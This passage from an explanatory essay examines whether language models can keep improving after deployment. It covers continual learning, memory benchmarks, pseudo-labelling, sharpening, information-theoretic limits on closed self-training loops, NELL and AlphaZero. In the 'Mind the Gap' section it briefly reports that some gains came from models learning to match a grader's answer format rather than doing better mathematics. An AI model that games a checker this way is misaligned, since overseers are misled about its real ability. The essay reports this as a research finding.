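Dohare and colleagues call this loss of plasticity. They found that it was associated with very large weights and with "dead" units, which output zero whatever the input. A dead unit's gradient is zero, so gradient descent can't revive it. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly replaces a small fraction of the least useful units with new, randomly initialised ones. The new units initially contribute nothing to the output, so adding them does no damage. Networks trained this way kept learning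 through the whole sequence. Penalising large weights also helped considerably.

These networks were tiny by the standards of 2026, and developers do not normally train a language model on thousands of unrelated tasks one after another. But the experiments show that a standard training program won't necessarily keep working if it runs for years.

### What researchers have proposed since

Language models forget less when they learn from their own attempts. In September 2025, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT compared fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning. When both had reached the same skill at a new task, the model trained with reinforcement learning had kept more of its earlier abilities. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones, which the team measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

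$$D = \sum_a p_{\text{new}}(a) \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(a)}{p_{\text{old}}(a)}$$

Suppose a model answers a question with A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20%, and both B and C are correct. The smallest change that removes the error keeps B and C in proportion, at 60% and 40%, and gives $D = \log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the examples always give C, the model must learn to always answer C, and $D = \log 5 \approx 1.61$. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers the model already gives, so it tends to find solutions close to the original model. In one artificial task, the team constructed labels as close as possible to the model's existing behaviour, and fine-tuning on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to come from staying close to the original model rather than from using rewards.

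Reinforcement learning still causes some forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks individual problems through a training run and finds some that a model learns to solve but later fails to solve. Replaying the model's earlier successful attempts helps it retain the ability to solve these problems.

In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta gave a language model a large bank of memory slots. For each new fact, they updated only the slots that the fact used much more than ordinary text did, which limits damage to existing knowledge, as in the two-weight example. After the model had learned a set of new facts, its score on an older set of questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when they updated all the weights, and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights.

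Nested learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed late in 2025, makes different parts of a model learn at different rates. In a transformer, the temporary values that attention uses change with every word, while the weights never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues treat these as the ends of a range and add blocks that update at rates in between, so that some adapt quickly and others retain information for longer. Their model, Hope, slightly outperformed transformers of the same size at predicting text and answering common-sense questions, and was better at finding details in long documents. The largest version had 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model.

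Hope can learn from any text it reads, because predicting the next word needs no labels. But predicting a company's emails well is a different task from answering them well, and the emails do not show which of the model's own replies would have been right.

### Where the labels come from

Most of the other methods need to be given correct answers or rewards. Elastic weight consolidation adds its penalty to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$, which for a classifier requires labels. The welding study, *When the Cross-Silo Federation Goes Offline*, uses verified labels for the new classes so that labelling errors can't affect the comparison. That is sensible experimental design, but it leaves out the problem of getting correct labels, which may be the hardest part of learning in a working factory.

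A model may badly need new data after deployment. Researchers divided records from Bosch milling machines into five periods and trained a classifier on the earliest to separate normal signals from abnormal ones. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.891 on data from that period but between 0.025 and 0.489 on data from the later ones. Sen, Goknil and colleagues (2023) built a system for this kind of industrial data that keeps learning from new sensor readings while replaying selected old data. Replay preserves what the model learned earlier, but it cannot determine which new signals are abnormal.

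The labelling can be a very large job. *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling* (2026) studies a classifier that identifies internet-connected devices from their network traffic. The devices' behaviour changes over time, but regular retraining could keep the classifier working well for two years. This took about 3.4 million labelled pieces of traffic, which the researchers consider prohibitive for a real network operator. Although the classifier's weights changed constantly, it still depended completely on labels.

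Sometimes a deployed model's task produces new labels without extra annotation. In *Predictive Repair Management Using a Multi-Head Attention Transformer and Online Learning*, Zhang, Cade and colleagues (2026) predict how long a vehicle will spend in a repair shop, using six categories from an hour to more than a week. The shop records when each job ends, so every prediction can eventually be checked against the actual time. The researchers trained the model on repairs from 2013 to 2020, had it predict the first four months of 2021, updated it with the actual times, and had it predict the next four months. To limit forgetting, they kept the updates small and made few passes through the new data.

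*Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes the same thing at a much larger scale. Its model predicts how fast a computing job will run on different hardware, so that a company can choose where to run it. The system records the measured speed of every job it places, and each night a program trains a new model on the last 30 days of records, about 750,000 attempts. No one labels the data, and the new model goes into service automatically.

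The claim that labels or rewards must come from people is weaker for systems like these, because their labels are measured outcomes. People still decided what to record and what the model should predict, and each model only gets better at predicting that one quantity. A model that predicts repair times will not start diagnosing faults, however many repair records it is trained on. The claim that models need a training signal to improve is unaffected, since a measured outcome is a signal.

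In *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources*, each label requires a computer search for the best settings, so new examples come in small batches. Labels can also come too late. A supplier may not know for weeks whether a delivery will be late, so the predictor in *Continual Test-Time learning in Supply Chain* (2026) adapts using signals it generates itself.

Continual learning thus shows that a model's weights are not always frozen after deployment, but it does not refute the claim that a model needs a signal to learn from. A deployed system can learn to recognise a new kind of fault without forgetting the old ones, provided that something identifies the new fault.

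### Teaching by definition: Voxelurn

A model has to work out a rule from many labels, each giving the right answer for one case, but a definition can give it the rule directly. In *Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning*, Wang, Ginn and colleagues (2017) built Voxelurn to learn from definitions. Szlam and colleagues mentioned Voxelurn as a system that improves within a framework its designers set, and hoped to do something similar through conversation.

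Voxelurn is a world of coloured blocks. It starts with a small programming language that can add, move and select blocks, repeat an action and test conditions. When a user types a command the system can't interpret, it prompts the user to define it with commands it can already interpret. One user defined "add palm tree" as adding a trunk, moving to the top and adding leaves, then defined each of those steps in simpler commands until they were all expressed in the core language. Other users could then type "add palm tree" or use it in their own definitions.

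The system also generalises. If a user defines "add red top times 3" as "repeat 3 [add red top]", it looks for parts that the two phrases share. It replaces them with slots and obtains the rule

$$\text{add } C\ D \text{ times } N \;\rightarrow\; \text{repeat } N\ [\text{add } C\ D]$$

where $C$ is any colour, $D$ any direction and $N$ any number. One definition now covers "add blue left times 7". The same phrases also give a broader rule, in which any action followed by "times $N$" means doing it $N$ times. When a command has several possible meanings, the user picks one, and the system adjusts its weights to make that choice more likely next time.

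Users of an earlier system taught it entirely by choosing from lists of possible results. That would not have worked here because there would be too many results to list. Even the small box that holds a palm tree, which is 3 by 3 by 4 blocks with ten possible colours for each block, has $10^{36}$ possible contents.

Wang and colleagues paid 70 people to build with Voxelurn over three days. The participants made 230 structures, and 85.9% of the last 10,000 accepted commands used language that users had added. The researchers did not prepare a dataset for the things people built, such as palm trees and monsters. *Precise but Natural Specification for Robot Tasks* (2018) describes a similar system for robots, in which people mostly used commands that others had defined. But two participants, presumably with little programming experience, defined few commands and gave long step-by-step instructions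 instead.

Voxelurn is a good counterexample to the claim that a new ability needs a new dataset or reward function. People still provide the signal, but they do so much more efficiently and without an engineer. Every definition has to reduce to the core language, so users can combine its operations in endless ways but can't add an operation it lacks, such as making a sound. Wang and colleagues also had to stop users from redefining the core commands, because a word like "red" came to mean many different colours and the confusion spread. So even a system that learns from users' definitions needs some protection for its existing language.

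### Continual Learning Bench

Language-model agents can also keep what they learn outside their weights, in a long context or a file. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tested how well this works. It has 301 problems in six sequences. The problems in each sequence share some hidden structure that an agent can discover only through experience.

The six domains are software engineering, databases, radio signals, disease studies, sales forecasting and poker. In the database sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews, using at most 15 exploratory queries for each. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. An agent that remembers these details can answer later questions with fewer queries and so earn a higher reward. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and reformat columns,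 and some of what the agent knows becomes wrong. In the radio sequence, transmitters stop transmitting for long periods, and the agent has to keep them on its map. The poker opponent follows a fixed strategy with weaknesses the agent can exploit.

A strong model may do well on all of these without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues run each system twice. In one run it keeps its memory from problem to problem, and in the other it starts afresh each time. The gain on problem $t$ is the difference in reward:

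$$g_t = r_t^{\text{memory}} - r_t^{\text{fresh}}$$

They then divide the average gain by the room for improvement, which is the highest possible reward minus the average reward without memory. If an agent scores 0.2 out of 1 without memory and 0.4 with it, its gain is $0.2/0.8$, or 25%, of the room for improvement.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, was also the simplest, and it captured 25.4%. The table compares memory methods for the two models the team tested most widely.

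| Model | Way of remembering | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, a coding agent that condenses long histories | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad the model edits | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts and retrieves facts | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history | 20.1% | $18.4 |
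| GPT-5.4 | Codex, a coding agent that condenses long histories | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad the model edits | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that dedicated memory systems do worse than keeping the full history. This is true of the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 matched plain history on gain and trailed it only on total reward. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page has since been updated with revised figures. In late November, Mem0 was ahead of plain history on gain with GPT-5.4, by 22.4% to 18.9%. Plain history and Claude Code shared the top score of 24.1%.

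The agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. Memory systems could make this worse by storing a false generalisation or an outdated fact. The best system clearly learned from the sales and radio sequences but hardly improved at poker, software or disease studies. No system found the pattern in the disease studies, although experts had confirmed that there was one to learn.

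The benchmark does not test any method that updates weights, so it cannot show whether learning in the weights would work better. It also gives a reward after every problem, while many workplaces give no such clear feedback. Its models are also old, since in late November the leaderboard still had the paper's 12 systems and nothing newer than Claude Opus 4.7.

### Practice at a board game

More recent models do seem to learn better from experience. Epoch AI, a research group, tests this with *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. An agent plays the opening segment repeatedly, taking notes, and can complete up to 21 objectives each time. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that in July the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed flat over 30 playthroughs. The agents kept making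 the same tactical mistakes and tried few of the possible card decks, even though most of their games did not count, so they could experiment freely.

To separate learning from general ability, Epoch AI now compares an agent's best score after eight practice games with its best score when it plays only two games, both of which count. In the summer, practice did not improve scores and sometimes lowered them. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, practice added five objectives to Claude Opus 5.5's score in one setting and two to three to the scores of other leading models. Epoch AI attributes the change to better notes. In July, an outside audit had found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes, a problem much like the stale beliefs in Continual Learning Bench.

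All of this learning happened with frozen weights, so an agent can now learn from use even if its weights are fixed. The gains last only as long as the notes do, but an employer whose agent gets better at a job this way has little reason to care where the knowledge is stored.

### What laboratories do with released models

As of early December 2026, no leading laboratory appears to have announced a general-purpose model whose weights keep changing as people use it. Instead, they release new versions quite often. For example, Snorkel AI lists results for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, and for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Some companies train later models on users' conversations if their settings allow it, so use can eventually affect the weights, but only through a training run that engineers have planned.

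In January, Demis Hassabis said that Google was looking into models that keep learning from the world after training, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*. The article compares the idea to how AlphaZero learned chess and Go, but Hassabis warned that the real world is far messier than a game.

A narrower product has already done it. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it retrains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The company releases a new version, records which suggestions people accept, and trains on the results, with each cycle of release and data collection taking about two hours. An accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for a suggestion is

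$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model learns to stay silent when the chance is below one in four. Cursor reported that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and that people accepted them 28% more often. Its weights hardly stay still for an afternoon, but employees wrote the reward rule, users provide the judgements, and the task is always to suggest the next edit.

General-purpose models are harder to update like this. A single set of weights may serve millions of people, so anything the model learned from one company's files could show up in another company's answers. Notes avoid the problem because each customer can have a separate file. Most conversations also end without feedback as clear as an accepted edit.

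Constant learning can make a model worse even when it has a clear signal to learn from. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests a program that warns when a robot is about to fail and keeps learning from each run. After the robot's task changed, the program modestly outperformed a frozen version in some settings. Before any change, it did worse, with an average score of 0.56 against the frozen version's 0.62. Frequent updates also require frequent testing. For robots, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends logging what happens in use, identifying gaps, collecting data to fill them, training a new version offline, and releasing it only after it passes tests of both new and old skills. The robot would gather much of the experience itself, but its weights would change only when a new version is released.

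## Self-training: learning from labels the model makes itself

Continual learning keeps updating a model's weights after deployment, but most of its methods still need an outside source of correct answers. In self-training, the model supplies the answers itself. If this worked for every task, it would refute the human-source claim, which holds that a standard model's training signal must come from a dataset or reward function that people built.

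### Pseudo-labelling

Suppose a hospital has 500 photographs of skin conditions with a dermatologist's diagnosis and 100,000 without one. An engineer can use both sets in four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the 500 diagnosed photographs.
2. Run it on the other 100,000, and record its answer to each one along with the probability it assigns to that answer.
3. Keep the photographs for which that probability is above some threshold, such as 95%, and treat the answers as labels.
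4. Retrain the classifier on the old and new labels together, then go back to step 2.

Dong-Hyun Lee called these machine-made labels "pseudo-labels" in 2013, though the idea goes back to the 1960s.

A model can learn from its own answers partly because the undiagnosed photographs carry information too. If each photograph is a point, with similar photographs close together, two conditions may form two separate clumps. With few diagnosed examples, the classifier may draw its boundary through the edge of one clump. It will still be confident about points deep inside each clump, and retraining on its answers for those points tends to move the boundary into the empty space between the clumps. This helps only if the clumps match the diagnoses.

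The confidence threshold is a weak safeguard. The object classifier described earlier gave an okapi a 96% probability of being a zebra, because "okapi" was not among its 1,000 names. A 95% threshold would accept that label, and retraining on it would reinforce the mistake. The procedure would never add a new name, no matter how many okapi photographs it processed, because every pseudo-label comes from the existing list.

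### When a vote improves the labels

With language models, engineers often have the model answer the same question several times and use the most common answer as the label. Take a yes-or-no question that the model gets right with probability $p$ on each independent try. The majority of five tries is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

If $p$ is 60%, this comes to 68%. If $p$ is 40%, it comes to 32%. Training on the vote therefore strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. Suppose that each round of training works perfectly, so that a single try becomes as accurate as the previous round's vote:

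| Rounds of training | Question that starts at 60% | Question that starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 68% | 32% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

A model given equal numbers of both kinds of question would score 50% on average before training and after every round, though its answers would become more consistent. If 70% of the questions were of the first kind, its average score would start at 54% and climb towards 70%. Voting could not raise it further, because the model's most common answer was right on only 70% of the questions to begin with.

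In real training, learning from one question changes the model's answers to others. Voting also works better on questions with many possible answers. If the model gets a sum right 40% of the time and its mistakes scatter over dozens of numbers, the right answer will usually get the most votes. But a model that is always right on the same 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest gains nothing from answering them again.

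### NELL

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, was one of two systems that Szlam and colleagues credited with improving within a human-designed framework. Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started it in January 2010. It ran day and night for years, extracting claims from web pages, such as that Paris is a city and that the Seine flows through it.

People wrote NELL's initial list of about 300 categories, such as rivers and musical instruments, and about 500 relations (Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues, *Machine Knowledge*, 2021). They also provided 10 to 20 examples of each, according to a talk that Mitchell (2010) gave at the University of Washington. NELL then did pseudo-labelling on a very large scale by alternating between two steps. It re-estimated its confidence in each belief by combining the evidence from its various learners, and it retrained the learners on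 the updated beliefs.

Mitchell gave an example of how such a loop goes wrong. A program starts with Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle and Cupertino as cities, and learns that city names often follow "mayor of" and "live in". It uses those phrases to find San Francisco and Austin, but it also adds "denial", which can follow "live in" too. It then learns the phrase "traits such as" from "denial", and adds "anxiety" and "selfishness" to its list of cities.

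Mitchell's remedy was to train many learners together and check them against one another. One NELL learner classified a phrase by its spelling, another by the words around it, and another by the web tables it appeared in, and all of them were supposed to agree. "Denial" can follow "live in", as a city would, but it is unlikely to share a table column with Austin and Berlin. If two learners each accept a false city 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both accept it only 1% of the time. This benefit disappears if they make the same mistakes, so the learners need to use different evidence.

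The categories also constrained one another. An instance of a category had to belong to the broader categories above it and could not belong to any category that people had marked as incompatible with it. Weikum and colleagues count more than 4,000 learning tasks and over a million constraints. NELL promoted a belief only when its confidence in that belief reached 0.9. Giménez-García, Duarte and colleagues (2018), in *NELL2RDF*, report that about 3.6 million of more than 50 million candidate beliefs had passed this test.

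Even so, people occasionally had to step in to stop NELL from drifting. Over its first 802 rounds they sent about 85,000 corrections, nearly all of them for false beliefs. That is only two or three a month for each category or relation, so NELL did far more of the labelling than people did. The Carnegie Mellon group tested versions of NELL from different points between 2010 and 2016 and found that its reading had become more accurate.

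NELL was poor at detecting when a task was finished. The world has about 200 countries, but NELL kept searching for more, learning false ones and later unlearning them. It could also propose new relations between categories, and the group added 62 of these after people had filtered the proposals. Each new relation gave NELL new things to learn, so this was a small step towards a system that sets its own tasks. Otherwise, NELL learned examples of categories and relations that people had chosen.

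### Sharpening

Language models raise the question more directly, because a model can write its own answers, judge them and train on the ones it prefers, without any new text from outside. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue that this can help, even though it cannot create information the model lacks, because models contain "hidden knowledge" that is hard to extract. A model is often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one, and self-training can use its judgements to improve its answers.

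They call this sharpening. Let $r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$ be the score a model gives to answer $y$ on question $x$, with no outside help. A sharpened model is one that reliably gives the answer with the highest score:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$$

The simplest score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer. A model doesn't necessarily give its most probable answer, because it writes one word at a time. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to starting with word A and 40% to starting with word B. The best continuation after A has a probability of 30%, so that whole answer has a probability of 18%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, for a total of 36%. A model that always picks the most probable next word will give the answer that starts with A, although the one that starts with B is twice as probable.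 Calculating the probability of a written answer is easy, even though finding the most probable answer is extremely hard in the worst case.

The method samples many answers to each question, keeps the one with the highest score, and fine-tunes the model on those answers. The model can then do in one attempt some of what previously took many. Huang and colleagues found that picking the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat choosing the most likely word at each step, and that models trained on the selected answers also improved.

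They also proved that this method needs coverage, meaning that the original model must already have a reasonable probability of giving good answers. This is a mathematical version of one of Schaul's conditions for self-improvement. If a model gives a good answer 1% of the time, 50 samples have about a 39% chance of including at least one. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is 0.5%, so there is usually no good answer to select. Huang and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can work with less coverage.

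### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model could gain from its own judgement. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers from model $f$, and let $f_g$ be what remains after a verifier $g$ has filtered them. The generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

and in self-training the same model plays both parts. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 answers are right, and it accepts 24 of those along with 28 of the 70 wrong ones. It keeps 52 answers, of which 46% are right, so the gap is 16 percentage points. A model that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a gap of zero, however many answers it gets right.

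On general-knowledge questions, the gap was below one point for every model in the Qwen-2 family, even though the largest answered 41% of them correctly. A model that has never come across a fact cannot check it either. Checking a finished Sudoku grid is much easier than solving one, yet only the largest models gained anything on four-by-four puzzles. The Qwen-2 model with 72 billion weights solved 9% of the puzzles, and filtering would raise that to 26%. The smaller models could hardly solve the puzzles and could not usefully check solutions. A task that is easy to verify in theory can therefore still be too hard for a particular model to verify.

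Repeating the process did not help for long. On school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Some of the apparent progress in the first round came from the two smaller models learning to write their answers in the format the marking program required, rather than from better mathematics.

Song and colleagues also counted how many questions a model got right at least once within a given number of attempts. This number rose with training when the model had a few attempts and fell when it had many, probably because the model was discarding rare correct answers that it could not recognise. The same effect appears in the voting example, where ten attempts at the 40% question include a right answer 99% of the time at the start but only 39% of the time after three rounds.

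### Knights and Knaves

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues at Google, June 2026) compares self-training directly with training on the true answers. It uses logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If Ann says "Bob and I are both knaves", she cannot be a knight, because her statement would be false. So she is a knave, and since she is lying, Bob must be a knight. A program can produce any number of these puzzles, each with one provable solution, and can make them harder by adding people.

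The researchers gave Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, a set of puzzles without their solutions. The model proposed several solutions to each puzzle and then, under a different prompt, judged each solution several times. The researchers labelled a solution good if enough of the verdicts were "correct" and bad if enough were "incorrect". They discarded the unclear cases and trained the model to prefer the good solutions to the bad ones. They compared this method with oracle supervision, which sorts the proposed solutions using the true solutions instead of the model's verdicts.

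The table shows the accuracy of the model with 4 billion weights on puzzles with two to eight people. The model scored 31.0% before training. The right-hand column gives its accuracy when the last or only stage of training used the true solutions.

| Training | Own judgements throughout | True solutions in the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| One round, puzzles with 2–3 people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| One round, with the model revising rejected solutions | 42.2% | 46.6% |
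| Three rounds | 44.1% | 52.6% |
| Puzzles with 2–3 people, then 4–5 | 44.8% | 53.3% |

Qi and colleagues put the shortfall at 8 to 13 points, but they compare every method with 53.3%, which took two stages of training. Between methods with the same number of stages, the shortfall is about 4 to 9 points. The model also reached 53.3% whether the first stage used true solutions or its own judgements, so self-training prepared it equally well for the second stage. However, the left-hand column shows the best of several voting thresholds. In the third round, accuracy ranged from 40.4% to 44.1% depending on the threshold, and a system without true answers would have had no sure way to pick the best one.

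Model size made a large difference. The 12-billion-weight model rose from 47.5% to 52.8% by criticising and revising its own solutions, almost matching the 53.6% it reached with true solutions. The 1-billion-weight model rose from 7.8% to 8.4% at best, and some thresholds made it worse. It reached 12.5% with true solutions, so it could have improved more than it did with its own.

The 4-billion-weight model was surprisingly poor at judging solutions. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, it accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. Filtering on those verdicts would raise the share of right solutions from 50% to only 55%, but a single round of training raised accuracy by almost ten points. Apparently, verdicts that are only slightly informative can still improve a model when there are many of them.

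Qi and colleagues see their results as support for sharpening. Self-training made the model more likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt but hardly changed how many it could solve at least once in 32 attempts. It mostly made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve in some attempts.

The gains were smaller on ordinary mathematics. After training on a broad collection of problems, many of which no program can check, the 4-billion-weight model improved from 75.8% to 77.4% on one standard test and fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on another. The likely cause is that the model could not tell a sound argument from a plausible but flawed one, though Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the training problems may have been too different from the tests.

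### The argument from information

Some researchers think these limits follow from a theorem. Their argument concerns a closed loop, which receives no outside information once it has started. Many systems called self-improving are not closed in this sense. Under the definition in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), the process only has to run without continual human input, and it can use outside verifiers and teacher models.

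Let $X$ be some unknown part of the world, and let $Z_t$ be the state of the system after round $t$, including its weights and any stored data. The mutual information $I(X; Z_t)$ measures, in bits, how much the state reduces uncertainty about $X$. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Everything the system has learned about $X$ is in its state $Z_t$.
2. In a closed loop, the next state $Z_{t+1}$ depends only on $Z_t$ and on random choices that have nothing to do with $X$.
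3. According to the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, it follows that $I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t)$.
4. The system therefore never has more information about the world than it started with.
5. Getting better at a new task takes more information about the world than the system started with.
6. So a closed loop cannot get better at a new task.

A small example shows why the theorem holds. A coin lies under a cup, and a witness who saw it land writes down the correct side 80% of the time. The note contains 0.28 bits of information about the coin, out of a possible 1. Someone then copies the note, making a mistake 10% of the time. The copy is right 74% of the time and contains 0.17 bits. Nobody can recover the lost information by studying the copy, or get more than 0.28 bits by studying the original note.

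Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* that a closed loop, which trains on its own outputs, stops gaining information once those outputs cover everything the model can reach. A common way to keep it learning is to bring in outside data. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) makes this argument formally and names three things that open the loop: new data from people, feedback from an environment, and a fixed verifier that does not depend on the model. It also predicts that real loops will get worse over time, because each round works from a limited sample and loses a little information. In one case it describes, a model's judge kept producing plausible critiques while the quality of the work collapsed, and nothing inside the loop revealed the problem.

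The extreme form of this decline is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a series of models, each on text from the one before, and the later models lost the rarer kinds of content and eventually produced nonsense. If a phrase appears in 1% of a model's texts and the next model trains on 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that none contains the phrase. The new model then has no example of it to learn from or pass on. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that keeping the original human data in the training set prevents the collapse, so collapse is a greater risk for loops that replace their data than for loops that add to it.

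Accuracy often declines during self-training, even when models filter their answers. Wang and colleagues ran six methods, including the self-play system R-Zero, for 15 rounds each, and in every case accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. They also found a way to anticipate the fall without labelled data. After each round, they fitted a small language model to the text the system had just produced and tested whether the next round's text was harder to predict. When it no longer was, the system had stopped producing anything new. Ending training at that point, instead of completing all 15 rounds, raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%.

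### Whether computation can add knowledge

The theorem is sound, so any weakness in the argument must lie in the other premises. The second premise, that nothing from outside affects the next state, is false for NELL, which kept reading the web, and for a hospital's classifier that receives new photographs every week, even if nobody labels them.

The fifth premise, that a new task takes new information, holds for facts such as the population of a town the model has never read about, but it doesn't hold for every task. The clues of a Sudoku, for example, already determine its solution. Someone with unlimited time would have no uncertainty about the solution, so it adds no information in the theorem's sense, and the theorem sets no limit on how good a closed loop could become at Sudoku. Even *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which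 is sceptical of self-improvement, accepts that more computation can give better access to what fixed data already imply, though it argues that computation cannot go beyond what they imply.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to measure this kind of gain. They argue that standard information theory leads to odd conclusions because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing itself. The rules of chess and the program's learning algorithm both have short descriptions, so by the usual measures the trained network contains almost no information, although it plays better than any human.

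Their alternative starts from an observer with limited computing time, who wants the shortest possible description of some data $x$. The description has two parts: a program $q$ that predicts the data, and whatever extra bits are needed to correct its predictions. The best program is

$$q^{*} = \arg\min_{q} \Big\{\, |q| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{q(x)}\big] \Big\}$$

where $|q|$ is the program's length in bits, and the search covers only programs that run within the time limit. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, which is the amount of structure this observer can learn. The second term measures what still looks random to the observer.

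A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a network on the data and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss. On random digits, the loss never falls, so the area is close to zero. On one sentence repeated a million times, the loss falls almost at once, so the area is also small. On varied, well-structured text, the loss keeps falling for a long time, so the area is large.

Computation can increase epiplexity. In Conway's Game of Life, simple rules determine which cells on a grid live or die at each step. An observer with unlimited computing power could apply the rules, but one with less power does better to learn the patterns that emerge, such as "gliders", which move across the grid and interact in predictable ways. The observer with less power therefore learns more structure than the rules contain. Similarly, a model could learn something useful from data it generates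 from what it already has.

This is a good answer to the premise that a new task needs new information, but it does not show that a model's own judgement is good enough to guide its training. Most computation produces nothing worth learning, and AlphaZero had the rules of chess to determine who had won each game. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular new task, since the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to that task.

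The experiments fit this reading. Models gained nothing from checking themselves on general-knowledge questions, where the information argument applies in full. Knights and Knaves puzzles contain everything needed to solve them, so the argument does not rule out a score of 100% and cannot explain why self-training took the 4-billion-weight model only to 44.8%. The model's unreliable judging probably explains the shortfall, because replacing its verdicts with true solutions immediately raised the score.

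### How far self-training reaches

Self-training reduces the need for labels. NELL used only a few examples of each category and occasional corrections, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model did nearly as well without solutions as with them. The human-source claim is therefore too strong if it means that people must label the data for every improvement. The signal claim still holds, because a model's own labels help only when they are right more often than chance.

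Self-training seldom takes a model to a new task. A classifier chooses its pseudo-labels from its existing list of names. A language model has no such list, but it must sometimes produce a good answer and recognise it as good, so it must already be able to do the task to some extent. After training on puzzles with up to five people, the 4-billion-weight model doubled its score on puzzles with six to eight, from 10.3% to 20.6%. This is useful progress without labels, but on harder examples of the same task. With true solutions in the second stage, the score reached 29.8%.

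A large enough model might be able to check its work on a task that nobody had prepared data for, as the biggest Qwen model could with Sudoku. Self-training would then make it better at that task, contrary to the 2019 criticism. Someone would still have to choose the task and supply the problems, unless the model could also write its own.

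## Self-play: learning from problems the system sets itself

In the self-training experiments, the problems came from people or from programs that people had written. In self-play, a system supplies its own opponents or problems, so it can keep practising without anyone writing more. It still needs feedback on how well it has done, and self-play systems differ greatly in where they get it.

### AlphaZero

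In 2017, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go without seeing any human games. Given a position, its network outputs a probability $p_a$ for each legal move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, a search program tries several hundred continuations, concentrating on moves that look promising. The share of the search that goes to each move, $\pi_a$, is usually a better guide to good play than $p_a$.

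AlphaZero plays both sides until the game ends with result $z$. For each position in the game, training then reduces

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

The first term improves the network's predictions of who will win. The second brings its initial move probabilities closer to those produced by the search. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network a better target.

The opponent is always exactly as strong as AlphaZero, so the games stay at a useful level of difficulty. At first both sides play almost at random, but even accidental wins contain some information about which positions are good. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, by 155 wins to 6, with the rest drawn.

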